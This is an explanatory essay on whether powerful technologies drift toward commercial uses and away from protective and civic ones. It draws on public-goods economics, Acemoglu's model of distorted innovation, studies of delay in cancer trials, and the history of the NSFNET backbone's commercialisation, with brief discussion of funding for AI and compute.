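# Why powerful tools drift toward commercial uses and away from protective or civic ones

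## What does it mean to say that powerful tools drift toward commercial use?

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is one that many trades can adapt to their own ends. Paying customers strongly influence what its makers build first, so uses that protect or inform everybody may come late or stay short of money. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who then advised the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, raised this possibility for artificial intelligence in an interview published in February 2026 by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had asked whether AI companies would willingly turn their systems to society's problems during a period of very fast progress. Cotra thought they might prefer to "make normal goods and services", and noted that society does not spend a large share of its income on biodefence or cyberdefence today. Wiblin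 added moral philosophy to the list, and Cotra agreed, saying "That's not what people want to pay for."

### Three claims inside one word

"Drift" conflates three claims, any one of which can be true when the other two are false. The share claim is that most use of a powerful tool becomes commercial. The shortfall claim is that protective and civic uses are underfunded, meaning that another dollar spent on them would bring society more than a dollar of benefit. The displacement claim is that commercial use takes people, machines or money that protective and civic uses would otherwise have had.

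Motor vehicles show how the share claim can be true and harmless. Imagine a country with 10 million vehicles, of which 50,000 are police cars, ambulances and fire engines. Emergency services then account for half of one percent of the fleet. But if another emergency vehicle would do less good than it costs, the country already has enough of them. Private buyers have also paid for most of the factories and repair shops that make an ambulance affordable, so commercial use has supported protective use. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that cars made drive-by shootings possible but the police got cars too, and that nobody can now picture a police force without computers.

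Commercial uses displace protective ones only when both need the same scarce resource. Cotra's example is computing power. A foundation that wanted to buy a great deal of AI labour for protective research might find it far too expensive, because the AI company could use the same chips to train its next model. In this example, the competing use is the company's own research, which is only indirectly commercial. Cotra suggests that the foundation could hedge by buying chips, renting them to commercial customers in ordinary times and taking them back in a crisis, or by holding shares that rise with the price of computing.

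Protective and civic tools can also fall short by arriving late. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that market forces will create most valuable AI applications soon after they become feasible, so it would be hard to bring an important one forward by decades. But markets take time to work and have gaps, and the paper argues that a deliberate push could speed up applications with weak commercial incentives by many months or even years. Whether that matters depends on how quickly the danger develops.

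### Commercial, protective, civic and military uses

A use is commercial if someone develops it because the people or firms who benefit will pay for it. A protective use prevents or limits harm to the public. A civic use serves shared knowledge, public decisions or public services. Military use is whatever armed forces and intelligence agencies buy, and it may protect, threaten or do both. Forethought's list of AI applications includes monitoring for pandemic pathogens, which is protective, and fact-checking and forecasting tools, which are mainly civic.

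These kinds overlap because "commercial" describes who pays and why, while "protective" and "civic" describe what the tool does. For example, a firm that buys antivirus software for its own machines is an ordinary customer, but it also protects strangers whose machines might otherwise have caught a virus from the firm's. Tools with a protective or civic purpose can still be dangerous. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power.

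"Defensive" can mislead here because it has two meanings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, uses "defensive technologies" for those that block weapons of mass destruction and limit the harm attackers can do, though it doubts that they will work well enough in every domain. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on risk management, uses "defense systems" to mean military systems as opposed to civilian ones. A bomber is part of a defence system but is no use against an epidemic, whereas a laboratory that finds a new virus in sewage limits harm and doesn't need to belong to an army. Anyone who reads "defensive" as "military" will count the whole defence budget as protective spending and conclude that protection is well funded.

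### Why people may not buy what they want

Markets can fail to produce something valuable even when people want it. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* explains that market failure occurs when prices do not accurately reflect social costs and benefits, or when the relevant market does not exist. One common cause is an externality, a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the transaction. Factory smoke is a harmful externality, while a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard provides a helpful one and earns nothing for it. A company that cannot charge for such benefits has little reason to do research that would produce more of them.

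A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that the supplier cannot keep out people who do not pay. The economist Paul Samuelson based his 1954 theory on non-rivalry, and Richard Musgrave added the test of exclusion in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a streetlight, which shines even on a neighbour who refused to help pay for it. National defence is the standard example of a public good, so military and protective uses sometimes coincide.

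Technology and law can move a good from one class to another. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital broadcasters can now exclude people who have not paid. Exclusion lets a firm earn money, but any price above zero turns away someone who would have benefited, even though serving one more user of a non-rival good costs nothing. A subscription database of disease outbreaks might be profitable and still leave poor towns uninformed.

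Suppose a network of stations for detecting new pathogens costs $50 million, and each of 1,000 cities values its warnings at $100,000. The total benefit is $100 million, twice the cost. No city buys the network, because it would pay $50 million for something worth $100,000 to it.

Sharing the bill would cost each city $50,000 and leave it $50,000 better off. But each mayor is tempted to keep the money, whatever the other 999 cities are expected to do. If they are expected to pay, the mayor will suspect that they can cover one missing share and that the city can get its full $100,000 of warnings for free. A mayor who expects them to hold back sees that $50,000 from a single city won't build a network. Economists call this free-riding, and if every mayor reasons this way, the cities forgo a net gain of $50 million.

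The cities could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless all 1,000 do. In theory this works because every city's signature is needed, but that also lets one stubborn city hold up the rest, and a city that values the warnings at only $40,000 will refuse to pay an equal share. If the contract lets a few cities stay out, each city again has a reason to stay out. CORE Econ calls such obstacles transaction costs and treats them as the typical reason private bargaining fails.

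Real people free-ride less than the mayors in this story. In a typical experiment, ten students receive €10 each and privately decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all ten give everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. If everyone were purely self-interested, the pot would be empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions usually reach between 40 and 60 percent of the best possible total, although they decline as the group repeats the game. Suppliers have also found ways around free-riding. British lighthouses, whose light any passing ship could use, got much of their money from dues that shipowners paid in port. The theory therefore gives better reason to expect too little of a public good than to expect none at all.

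### How much would be enough?

Samuelson's condition gives the efficient amount of a public good. It holds when the benefits that everyone would get from one more unit, added together, equal the cost of that unit:

MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

G is the amount of the good, n is the number of people (or cities), MBᵢ(G) is what one more unit is worth to person i, and MC(G) is what that unit costs. For bread, each buyer's marginal benefit must match the cost, because nobody else can eat the same loaf. A warning about a new virus reaches every city at once, so the cities' combined marginal benefit must match the cost. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, credits the economists Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with seeing this before Samuelson.

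The pathogen network illustrates the condition. Suppose each station costs $1 million, and when G stations already exist, one more is worth $3,000 − $40G to each city, so each new station adds less than the one before. All 1,000 cities together then value one more station at $3,000,000 − $40,000G, which equals $1 million when G is 50. Fifty stations cost $50 million and are worth a total of about $100,000 to each city, as before. A city acting alone would build no stations, because even the first is worth only about $3,000 to it.

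With 20 stations, another $1 million would add about $2.2 million of benefit, so the network would be underfunded. With 60, another $1 million would add only about $600,000, even though the whole network would still deliver $108 million of benefit for $60 million. A large total benefit is therefore weak evidence of underfunding. The comparison has to be between the cost of additional stations and the benefit they would add.

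Outside invented examples, these quantities are hard to find. A city that expects to be taxed in proportion to its answer has reason to understate what the warnings are worth. Samuelson recognized this difficulty in his 1954 paper, which Hammond quotes in *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of the theory: "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it." Bergstrom (1993) also notes, in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, that the simple rule holds only if taxes do not distort what people do. If raising $1 in tax costs the economy $1.20, the network should stop at about 45 stations.

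The efficient amount can also depend on who has the money. In Bergstrom's example, Claude cares more about a public good than Dorothy does. If their private incomes are equal, it is efficient to spend three-fifths of their joint wealth on the good. The fraction approaches two-thirds as private income shifts to Claude, and one-half as it shifts to Dorothy. So anyone who calls a use underfunded is partly accepting some distribution of income or proposing another.

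Stephen Enke, a contemporary of Samuelson, raised the more basic objection that most of what governments provide, from highways to police, serves each user less well when others use it too. He made the same point about defence against air attack. Samuelson conceded that the pure public good was an extreme and that real cases were blends. Most protective and civic uses are surely blends too, so the size of any shortfall will vary from one to the next.

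### What evidence would settle each claim

The share claim is the easiest to check, using budgets, sales and records of use. These need to cover more than one date because "drift" implies change over time, which excludes tools that were commercial from the start.

Low spending alone does not show a shortfall. Cotra's comparison with biodefence is about how much society spends, and the explanation that people do not want to pay for such things has two readings. People may care little about biodefence, so a small budget reflects their wishes. Or they may care a lot but, like the 1,000 cities, have no sensible way to buy it individually. Only the second case is a market failure. Useful evidence would include estimates of how much harm an extra dollar would prevent, or examples of worthwhile projects that stopped for lack of money. Even then, people could disagree about whose valuation counts,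 because those who wrongly believe there is no threat will want less protection than they would if they knew better.

Measuring displacement requires comparing what protective users have with what they would have had if the commercial market had stayed small, which nobody can observe. Rising chip prices would support the claim of displacement, as would specialists leaving public laboratories for companies. Cheaper equipment would count against it. Displacement may well be partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in studies of American public radio, each dollar of government money reduced private gifts by 12 to 19 cents. That figure shouldn't be applied to AI, but it shows that displacement can be real and still far from complete.

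History offers evidence on all three claims, but the way cases are chosen limits what it can show. Computer networks, satellite imaging and biotechnology attract attention because public money did much to start them and large markets followed. Choosing cases for that reason guarantees that the share claim will be true of them. Technologies that stayed in government hands, or that found few buyers and faded, are easier to overlook. These three histories can therefore show how drift happened in those cases, but not how often it happens or how likely it is for AI. A single clear exception is still enough to refute a claim that drift always happens.

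## Why would markets steer research away from protective and civic uses?

A firm choosing a research project compares the cost with the revenue it expects, which is usually less than the project's total benefit. Economists use the term "appropriability" for the share of the benefit that the firm can turn into revenue. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) traces the idea to early writers including Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. They argued that private firms do too little research because they keep only part of the value they create and have trouble raising money.

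Innovators may keep only a very small part of the value they create. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, cite William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that producers captured only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. For drug companies, they report estimates mostly between 2 and 20 percent. Other methods suggest a smaller gap. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a 2013 study by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that put the social return on innovation at about twice the private return.

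### Low capture and unequal capture

When firms keep only a small share of the value their research creates, they do less research, but the small share does not by itself change the direction of that research. Society gains from any project worth more than it costs, but a firm will pay for one only if the firm's share of the value exceeds the cost. If every firm keeps a tenth, none will fund a project worth less than ten times its cost. Firms still rank the remaining projects by value in the same order as society would, because every value is divided by the same number.

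When makers can keep a larger share of the value from some projects than from others, the most profitable project may not be the most valuable to society. Take two projects that each cost $10 million. A better photo filter is worth $20 million to society, and its maker can collect 60 percent of that, or $12 million. A cheaper test for new viruses in sewage is worth $200 million, but its maker can collect only 4 percent, or $8 million, because most of the benefit goes to people who never catch the disease or hear of the test. A firm would make $2 million on the filter and lose $2 million on the test, so it builds the filter. Society gains $10 million after costs and misses the $190 million it would have gained from the test.

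If both makers kept 4 percent, the firm would build neither product. If both kept 60 percent, it would build the test first. Stronger patents might raise both shares by half, to 90 percent for the filter and 6 percent for the test, making both projects profitable. But a firm with only one research team would still choose the filter, which would earn $8 million, compared with $2 million for the test. Increasing the total amount of research therefore does not necessarily improve its direction.

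Knowledge that helps people avoid harm is often especially hard to sell. Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial of whether a particular pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No company would pay for it, because anyone who heard the result could use it for free. A published correction to a false rumour is hard to sell for the same reason. A burglar alarm is easier to sell because the household that buys it gets most of the benefit. Protective and civic uses lose out when they benefit people other than the buyer, and the extent of that wider benefit varies greatly between uses.

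### A model of the direction of research

Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that the supplements work. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) uses this comparison to introduce a model of how scientists divide their effort between two kinds of technology.

The model has two sectors, such as preventive and curative medicine, or clean and dirty energy. Each sector makes its own product, and consumers buy a final good that combines the two. A fixed number of scientists each choose a sector, invent a machine for it and earn the profit from selling that machine. Scientists move toward the more profitable sector until both pay equally well, which determines how advanced one technology becomes relative to the other.

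A technology with more users sells more machines, which makes it more profitable and attracts scientists. But the sector that uses it also produces more, which lowers the price of its output, reduces that profit, and drives some scientists away. The first effect is stronger if the two sectors' inputs can replace each other fairly easily. Otherwise, the price effect is stronger.

A sector's markup is how far its price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, as a proportion of that cost. A high markup means more profit on each machine but fewer sales. In most cases, the net effect is to attract scientists. Because nobody pays for externalities, they don't affect where scientists go.

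Acemoglu then imagines a planner who can move scientists between sectors but cannot change prices. Let nₘ be the level of technology in sector 2 relative to sector 1 that the market produces, and nₛ the ratio that would be best for society. His condition is:

nₛ/nₘ = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here μ is a sector's markup and τ is the harm its technology does to outsiders. A technology that helps outsiders, as many protective ones do, has a negative τ. In the exponent, σ measures how easily the two sectors' inputs replace each other, and δ measures how much past progress in a sector makes further progress there easier. The condition applies when δσ is less than 1. When δσ is greater than 1, research ends up entirely in one sector.

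If the two sectors have equal markups and equal externalities, the ratio is 1 and the market gets the direction right. A ratio below 1 means too much research in sector 2. A larger exponent magnifies small differences. With equal markups and a 10 percent external harm in sector 2 alone, the ratio is 0.90 if the exponent is 1 but only 0.59 if it is 5.

Market size does not appear in the condition. It affects what scientists work on, but the planner would respond to it in the same way, since a technology with more users is also more useful. So a large commercial market is not in itself evidence of misdirected research. But this result depends on the model's single representative household, for whom a dollar is always worth the same. Where incomes differ, market size reflects wealth as well as need. Acemoglu cites work in which he and his co-authors found that medical research responds to the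 burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones.

### Estimates for automation, health care and energy

To quantify the condition, Acemoglu first estimated how strongly research responds to incentives. For automation, he used patents from 66 countries whose workforces were ageing at different rates, because a shortage of younger workers makes robots more attractive. For health care, he compared medical articles with the burden of 279 diseases in 193 countries. For energy, he used car patents from 3,412 firms that faced different fuel prices.

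He then estimated how far the market's incentives depart from social value. For automation, in the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*, he combined research suggesting that workers who lose their jobs see their wages fall by about 15 percent with an estimate of how much employment falls as robots spread, and arrived at an external harm of 7 percent. For energy, he took a published estimate that a ton of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage worldwide and counted only the roughly $26 that falls on the United States.

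He compared preventive and curative health care in two ways. The first used the markups of publicly traded companies, which were 46 percent for preventive firms and 170 percent for curative ones. The second used the health gained per dollar from 71 technologies, measured in years of life adjusted for quality. Preventive technologies produced about 60 percent more health per dollar than curative ones.

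| Technology with too much research | Difference between the sectors | Best ratio divided by market ratio | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, relative to other technologies | 7% external harm | 0.82 | About 1% |
| Curative medicine, relative to preventive (markups) | Markups of 170% and 46% | 0.43 | About 6% of health consumption |
| Curative medicine, relative to preventive (health gains) | 37% shortfall per dollar | 0.58 | About 18% of health consumption |
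| Fossil fuels, relative to clean energy | 13% external harm, US damage only | 0.44 | About 3% |

These are Acemoglu's estimates from five-year periods. If he counts worldwide climate damage, the best ratio for energy falls to about zero, meaning society would want almost no more fossil fuel research. He writes that the health-gains method shows a larger distortion than the markup method, but his table shows a smaller distortion with a larger welfare loss.

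Acemoglu calls his figures for externalities and markups "rough estimates" and considers them less certain than his estimates of how research responds. He describes the health care markups as only suggestive, because company accounts measure labour and capital badly. The accounts also don't separate lines of business, so a drug company that also makes vaccines cannot be counted on both sides of the comparison. For automation and energy he assumed equal markups, after finding too few clean-energy firms to measure. Halving the wage loss from automation raises the ratio from 0.82 to 0.91 and reduces the welfare loss to 0.2 percent.

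The health care result is the most relevant because preventive medicine is the clearest example of a protective technology in the three fields, although clean energy also protects the climate. Both methods produce results in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. But neither covers civic uses or protection against disasters that have not happened yet.

### Crowding into popular research

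Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a problem that would remain even if innovators kept all the value they created. When several teams chase the same discovery, one team's success deprives the others of the reward. A team deciding whether to join the race considers its own chance of winning but ignores how much its entry lowers the chances of the teams already there.

Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems. Solving one problem is worth $30 million, and solving the other is worth $12 million. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 40 percent chance of solving it. If both work on the same problem, their combined chance of solving it is only 50 percent, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

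Once one researcher has chosen the $30 million problem, the other can expect $7.5 million from working on it too, which is half of a 50 percent chance at $30 million. The $12 million problem offers an expected $4.8 million, so the second researcher also chooses the larger problem. Yet this raises the expected value of solving that problem by only $3 million. The other $4.5 million of the second researcher's expected gain is the first researcher's loss. Society would do better if the two worked on different problems.

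Competition over time makes the crowding worse. A valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so a planner would be in less of a hurry than competing teams, who may lose it to a rival. Teams also have to pay to move to new work each time a rival wins. In one rough calculation that includes these costs, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that competition delivers only about 28 percent of the value of the best allocation. Without the effects of time and moving costs, the loss in their example was much smaller, with the best allocation at most about 20 percent better than the market's.

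Patents do not solve this, because they give ownership of solutions when the difficulty is that nobody owns the problems. Prizes and academic careers may make it worse by attracting researchers to a few famous questions. Acemoglu suggests that something similar has happened in AI, with researchers admiring systems that match human abilities too much and neglecting tools that help people work. He did not try to measure that effect.

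Crowding can also draw researchers into protective work. According to the theory, researchers gather wherever the expected private return is highest, which can be on problems that are unusually easy or unusually valuable. During an epidemic, they might gather on vaccines. Crowding draws researchers away from protective and civic work mainly when they can capture so little of its value that the alternatives are more profitable.

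### Research that pays off late

Markets can also steer research away from protective uses because proving that they work takes a long time. Budish and colleagues examined this in cancer research. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before they begin testing a drug on patients, so each year of trials removes a year of protected sales. Delay harms the public too, but the public continues to benefit from the drug after the patent expires, so the firm loses a larger share of its benefit.

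If rivals copy a drug as soon as its patent ends, and the firm is no more impatient than society, the share of the drug's useful life that earns the firm a profit is:

1 − d^(T − L)

T is the length of the patent and L is the delay before sales begin, both in years. The number d discounts each later year for interest and for the chance that something better will replace the drug. With d at 0.95, a three-year delay leaves the firm with 58 percent of the drug's useful life, and an 18-year delay with 10 percent.

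Those delays come from two trials of prostate cancer treatments published in 2011. A biotechnology company funded the three-year trial, which enrolled patients whose cancer had spread. The National Cancer Institute funded the 18-year trial, which enrolled patients with early cancer, most of whom could expect to live for years.

Budish and colleagues tested whether this was typical by matching a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived. They sorted the data into 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Survival time is a good guide to how long a trial will take, because regulators generally want evidence that a drug helps patients live longer.

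The registry contained nearly 12,000 trials for metastatic cancers, which about 10 percent of patients survive for five years, and just over 6,000 for localized cancers, which about 70 percent survive for that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across all 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

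Leukaemias and lymphomas provide a way to check whether early cancers simply offer fewer promising ideas or attract less demand. Regulators often accept blood counts and similar measurements as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so trials can be short even when patients live for many years. Budish and colleagues found no tendency for blood cancers with higher survival rates to have fewer trials. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers. Where patients die quickly and trials are short anyway, the two groups had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study.

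This shows that delay discourages research, but a sensible public funder would also prefer quicker projects, so the team compared private with public trials. Long delays were associated with fewer trials of both kinds, and the association was significantly stronger for private ones. The registry listed no sponsor for about half of the trials, which weakens the comparison somewhat. The history of prevention drugs also suggests that delay deters private research more. All six that US regulators had approved relied either on publicly funded trials or on a substitute for survival as the measure of success.

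Budish and colleagues estimate that, because of long delays, US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. Only part of that loss is a market failure, because faster trials would help patients even if firms had perfect incentives.

The finding applies most directly to vaccines and other products that need long trials. Software can reach customers within months, so losing patent time during development matters much less for AI tools. Budish and colleagues also consider whether managers are too impatient, a problem that could affect any industry, but their data cannot separate its effect from that of patents.

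### Why buyers rely on other people's protection

So far the trouble has been on the side of the firm doing the research. Buyers can also discourage it by purchasing too little protection. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, model this for computer viruses. Each computer owner either pays for protection or risks a loss. A virus may attack a computer directly or spread to it from infected neighbours. In the simplest version, an owner buys protection if:

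c < (p_N − p_S) × ℓ

The price is c, the loss from infection is ℓ, and p_N and p_S are the chances of infection without and with protection.

If protection works perfectly, every buyer also makes the neighbours safer. That lowers p_N, the chance that an unprotected computer is infected, and gives the next owner less reason to buy. Suppose protection costs $20 and an infection costs $100. In Lelarge and Bolot's example, computers have ten neighbours on average, a 1 percent chance of direct attack and a 50 percent chance of catching the virus from each infected neighbour. With those numbers, their equations imply that about 79 percent of owners buy protection. The others face a 20 percent chance of infection, so their expected loss is $20 and they would gain nothing on average by paying $20 for protection.

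If another 5 percent of owners bought protection, bringing the total to 84 percent, the risk to an unprotected computer would fall to about 4.5 percent. The average owner's total cost, counting both protection and losses, would drop from $20 to about $17.50. But no owner wants to be part of that extra 5 percent, because each would pay $20 to avoid an expected loss of $4.50.

Lelarge and Bolot also found that, at a given price, better protection can lead fewer people to buy it. Low sales of a protective tool can therefore be a sign that it works well. If the perfect product is replaced with one that reduces the chance of catching the virus from an infected neighbour from 50 to 10 percent, the same equations imply that about 99 percent of owners buy it, because the virus is still common enough to worry about. With the perfect product, a fifth of owners can safely stop paying and rely on everyone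 else. All owners are still better off with the perfect product, since the average cost with the weaker one is higher, at about $25.50.

A product that stops direct attacks but not infection from neighbours is worth little while most neighbours are infected and much more once they are protected. Over a range of prices, either everyone buys it or nobody does, and both outcomes are stable. Persuading enough owners to buy it could lead the rest to do the same.

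Firms develop what they expect to sell, so weak demand can discourage research. Acemoglu cites a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein of three policies that made vaccines more profitable in the United States. In 1986 the government protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits, in 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began to pay the full cost of flu shots. Clinical trials of the affected vaccines became about two and a half times as likely. Finkelstein found no increase in patents, perhaps because the basic knowledge already existed, so the policies may have affected development more than discovery.

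### Where markets do pay for protection

People often pay to protect themselves, and firms respond. After erosion ruined farmland across the American Midwest during the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, crop innovation shifted toward the plants that had suffered most, according to research by Jacob Moscona that Acemoglu cites. More recent work by Moscona and Karthik Sastry found a similar shift toward crops exposed to extreme heat. A farmer whose crop fails bears much of the loss and will pay for a hardier seed, so the seed company can capture a good part of the benefit. Even in the network model, most owners buy protection at a moderate price.

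Insurance can extend this incentive to harm that spreads. An insurer that covers many computers on one network pays when one customer infects another, so it has reason to offer discounts for protection. Lelarge and Bolot recommend insurance based on their other work, although this model does not include it. But an insurer gains nothing from preventing harm to people it does not cover. It also needs some record of past losses to set a price, so insurance works much better for burglary than for an unprecedented disaster.

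Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to buy or develop safer technology. It works best when a court can identify who was responsible and they can pay. For example, a company with $1 billion in assets might sell a product that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

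Liability can also discourage protective products. A vaccine maker may have to compensate a patient who suffers a rare side effect, but it cannot charge people who avoided infection because others took the vaccine. That imbalance is one argument for the 1986 law. Finkelstein's overall result combines all three policies, so it does not show how much the law contributed.

Some sellers avoid free-riding by including protection in something people already want. If an operating system comes with virus protection, every customer pays for the protection without having to decide on it separately. Other sellers form clubs, which share the cost among members and exclude everyone else. The network of pathogen stations described earlier cost $50 million and gave each of 1,000 cities warnings worth $100,000. If its operator could send warnings only to subscribers, it could charge each city $60,000 and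 make a profit of $10 million. But an outbreak that goes unnoticed in a city outside the club can still reach the members.

Where none of these arrangements works, a government or foundation could direct research itself, but it may choose badly. Acemoglu acknowledges that governments have failed many times to pick winning technologies, and he assumes that firms and scientists are better at finding out what works. In his view, officials can leave that to them, measure markups and externalities, and adjust incentives to match.

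An official can reasonably estimate the damage from carbon dioxide, which researchers have studied for decades, although the estimate changes enormously depending on whether he counts harm outside the United States. The externality is much harder to estimate for an engineered pandemic or an AI accident, because its size depends on the probability of an event that has never happened. An official who greatly overestimates that probability could move scientists out of commercial work that would have done more good.

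## What happened when computer networks became commercial?

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a computer network that the US Department of Defense began funding in the late 1960s. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency wanted to connect its contractors' computers, which often could not exchange data because they were of different types. ARPANET used packet switching, which cuts a message into pieces that can travel by separate routes, so one broken line need not stop the message. The economist Shane Greenstein explains in *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations* (2011) that the military could see the value of communications that survived damage and of sharing expensive machines over long distances. Civilian uses were not among the agency's criteria, though it thought a healthy American computer industry was a military advantage.

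ARPANET was only for official government business, so Telenet opened in 1975 to serve commercial customers. Most universities also lacked access to ARPANET. In 1979, only 15 of the 120 university computer science departments were connected, according to Kesan and Shah's legal history of the internet's privatization, *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001). The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much of American science, created a second network, CSNET, for the departments without access. Industrial laboratories paid $30,000 a year to belong and universities paid $5,000 or less, which allowed CSNET to support itself.

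In 1986 the NSF opened NSFNET, a "backbone", or long-distance network that smaller networks join. It linked five supercomputer centres and was overloaded within a year. To upgrade it, the NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, working with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Their $14 million bid was the cheapest of the three the NSF considered, partly because IBM offered $10 million in equipment and services and MCI offered cheap lines. According to Karen Frazer's *NSFNET*, Merit's final report on the project, both companies hoped to learn a business they expected to grow. Most of the funding was still public. Kesan and Shah put the cost of the NSFNET programme at over $200 million, and think other public bodies and state-supported universities probably spent more than $2 billion on networking alongside it.

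### The rule against commercial traffic

The NSF's acceptable-use policy reserved the backbone for research and education. The June 1992 version, NSFNET (1992), allowed companies' research arms to use it for open scholarly work and stated that "use for other purposes is not acceptable." Because the restriction depended on the traffic's purpose, Lexis, which sells access to legal documents, could serve law students over the backbone but not Apple's lawyers.

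This created a conflict for the regional networks that connected universities to the backbone. The NSF had encouraged them to find commercial customers to spread the fixed costs and make connections cheaper for everyone. But the NSF banned those customers' ordinary business traffic from the backbone. Ellen Hoffman, a manager at Merit, asked whether a network that already served 30 Michigan colleges would have to build a whole new internet for the Ford Motor Company. In 1991, three commercial carriers agreed to connect their networks at an exchange where the ban did not apply. The NSF had understood that the ban would encourage companies to build such alternatives.

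At a 1990 workshop, Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, distinguished commercialisation, which meant letting businesses use the network, from privatisation, which meant ending the government's role in providing or subsidising it (workshop report, kept by the RFC Editor). A government could commercialise the network without privatising it, and the people involved disagreed about both. According to *Privatizing the Internet* (Abbate, 2010), scientists hoped to keep the network for academic work, Al Gore and other politicians favoured a wider one for research and education, and companies were eager to sell connections.

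The dispute became bitter after Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company, ANS, to run the backbone. ANS also sold commercial connections over the same equipment, and rival carriers complained that the NSF was helping it to compete with them. Congress held hearings in March 1992 and changed the law later that year. The NSF could now support networks used substantially for purposes beyond research and education, if those other uses would "tend to increase the overall capabilities of the networks" to support such work. In effect, the law required commercial traffic to help academic users and not displace them.

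Accounts differ on when the written policy changed. Kesan and Shah say the NSF relaxed it in late 1992. But Wolff (1993), replying to a critic on a mailing list, agreed that the NSF had not updated it since June 1992 and said that under the planned new design "we've all but done away with it." In practice the rule had loosened earlier. John Curran (2015), who worked on a regional network in New England, recalled that after a change around 1991 his colleagues no longer had to ask new customers for an educational reason to connect.

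The NSF closed the backbone on 30 April 1995. Regional networks then bought long-distance service from commercial carriers, with an NSF subsidy that fell from the full cost in the first year to a quarter of it in the fourth. The NSF (1995) estimated that without the backbone the average institution would pay about $1,500 more a year, an increase of 2.5 to 15 percent on typical connection costs of $10,000 to $60,000. The NSF kept paying for a faster experimental network that linked its supercomputer centres, on the principle that it should support what the market did not yet sell. Wolff argued that an agency with limited money must stop paying for things that have become ordinary products before it can start anything new.

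### What commerce added, and what grew on top of it

NSFNET grew quickly before it closed, from 217 connected networks in July 1988 to more than 50,000 across 93 countries in April 1995. Commercial carriers took over and made the internet far larger. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* gives 16 million internet users in 1995 and probably more than 3 billion about two decades later, when a single mobile connection could exceed the capacity of the old backbone. Greenstein says that many separate firms invested heavily during the commercial period, and that the spread of the internet brought better products and lower prices.

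It is uncertain how much of this came from the change of ownership. Greenstein (2000), in *Computers and the Internet*, points out that three things happened at almost the same time: the NSF lifted its restrictions, Netscape began the competition between web browsers, and tens of thousands of firms entered the business. Greenstein (2001) judges that the NSF was lucky to open the network to the market just as the World Wide Web was taking off. Public money had also paid for Mosaic, an early web browser, and by April 1995 the web already accounted for more packets on the public backbone than file transfer did. But the agencies that paid for the network had not foreseen most of its later uses, so it seems unlikely that they would have paid for all of them.

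Prices did not fall everywhere. Kesan and Shah found that a few large carriers dominated the new backbone market and could charge considerably more than their competitors. Smaller networks depended on them for access to the rest of the internet, and the NSF had not required carriers to connect with rivals on equal terms. The problem was worse in domain names, where the government gave one company, Network Solutions, a monopoly on registration. A buyer paid $3.9 million for the company in 1995, and the stock market later valued it at $21 billion. These failures came from weak competition rather than underfunding.

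Wikipedia is the clearest example of a civic use that grew on the commercial network. Volunteers write the encyclopedia, and anyone can read it for free. Bomis, a web company that earned money from advertising, paid for the project when it began in 2001, and a non-profit foundation took it over two years later. The site carries no advertising, and donors have given the foundation well over $100 million a year in the 2020s.

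Wikipedia would have had trouble qualifying for the backbone under the old acceptable-use policy, since most of its writers and readers are at home and belong to no research institution. It needed hundreds of millions of people to have connections, and people got connected mainly for other reasons, such as email, shopping and entertainment. A household that has paid for a connection to watch films can read an encyclopedia at almost no extra cost. In this case, civic and commercial uses shared equipment that commercial customers had largely paid for, so civic use did not have to outcompete commercial use.

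### Why security came late

ARPANET's designers already found it hard to get dissimilar computers to exchange data. Their users were a limited group of government bodies, universities and contractors, so controlling who could join probably gave much of the protection that encryption and identity checks would have to provide once strangers could connect. Building protection into the network itself can also slow traffic and make later changes harder.

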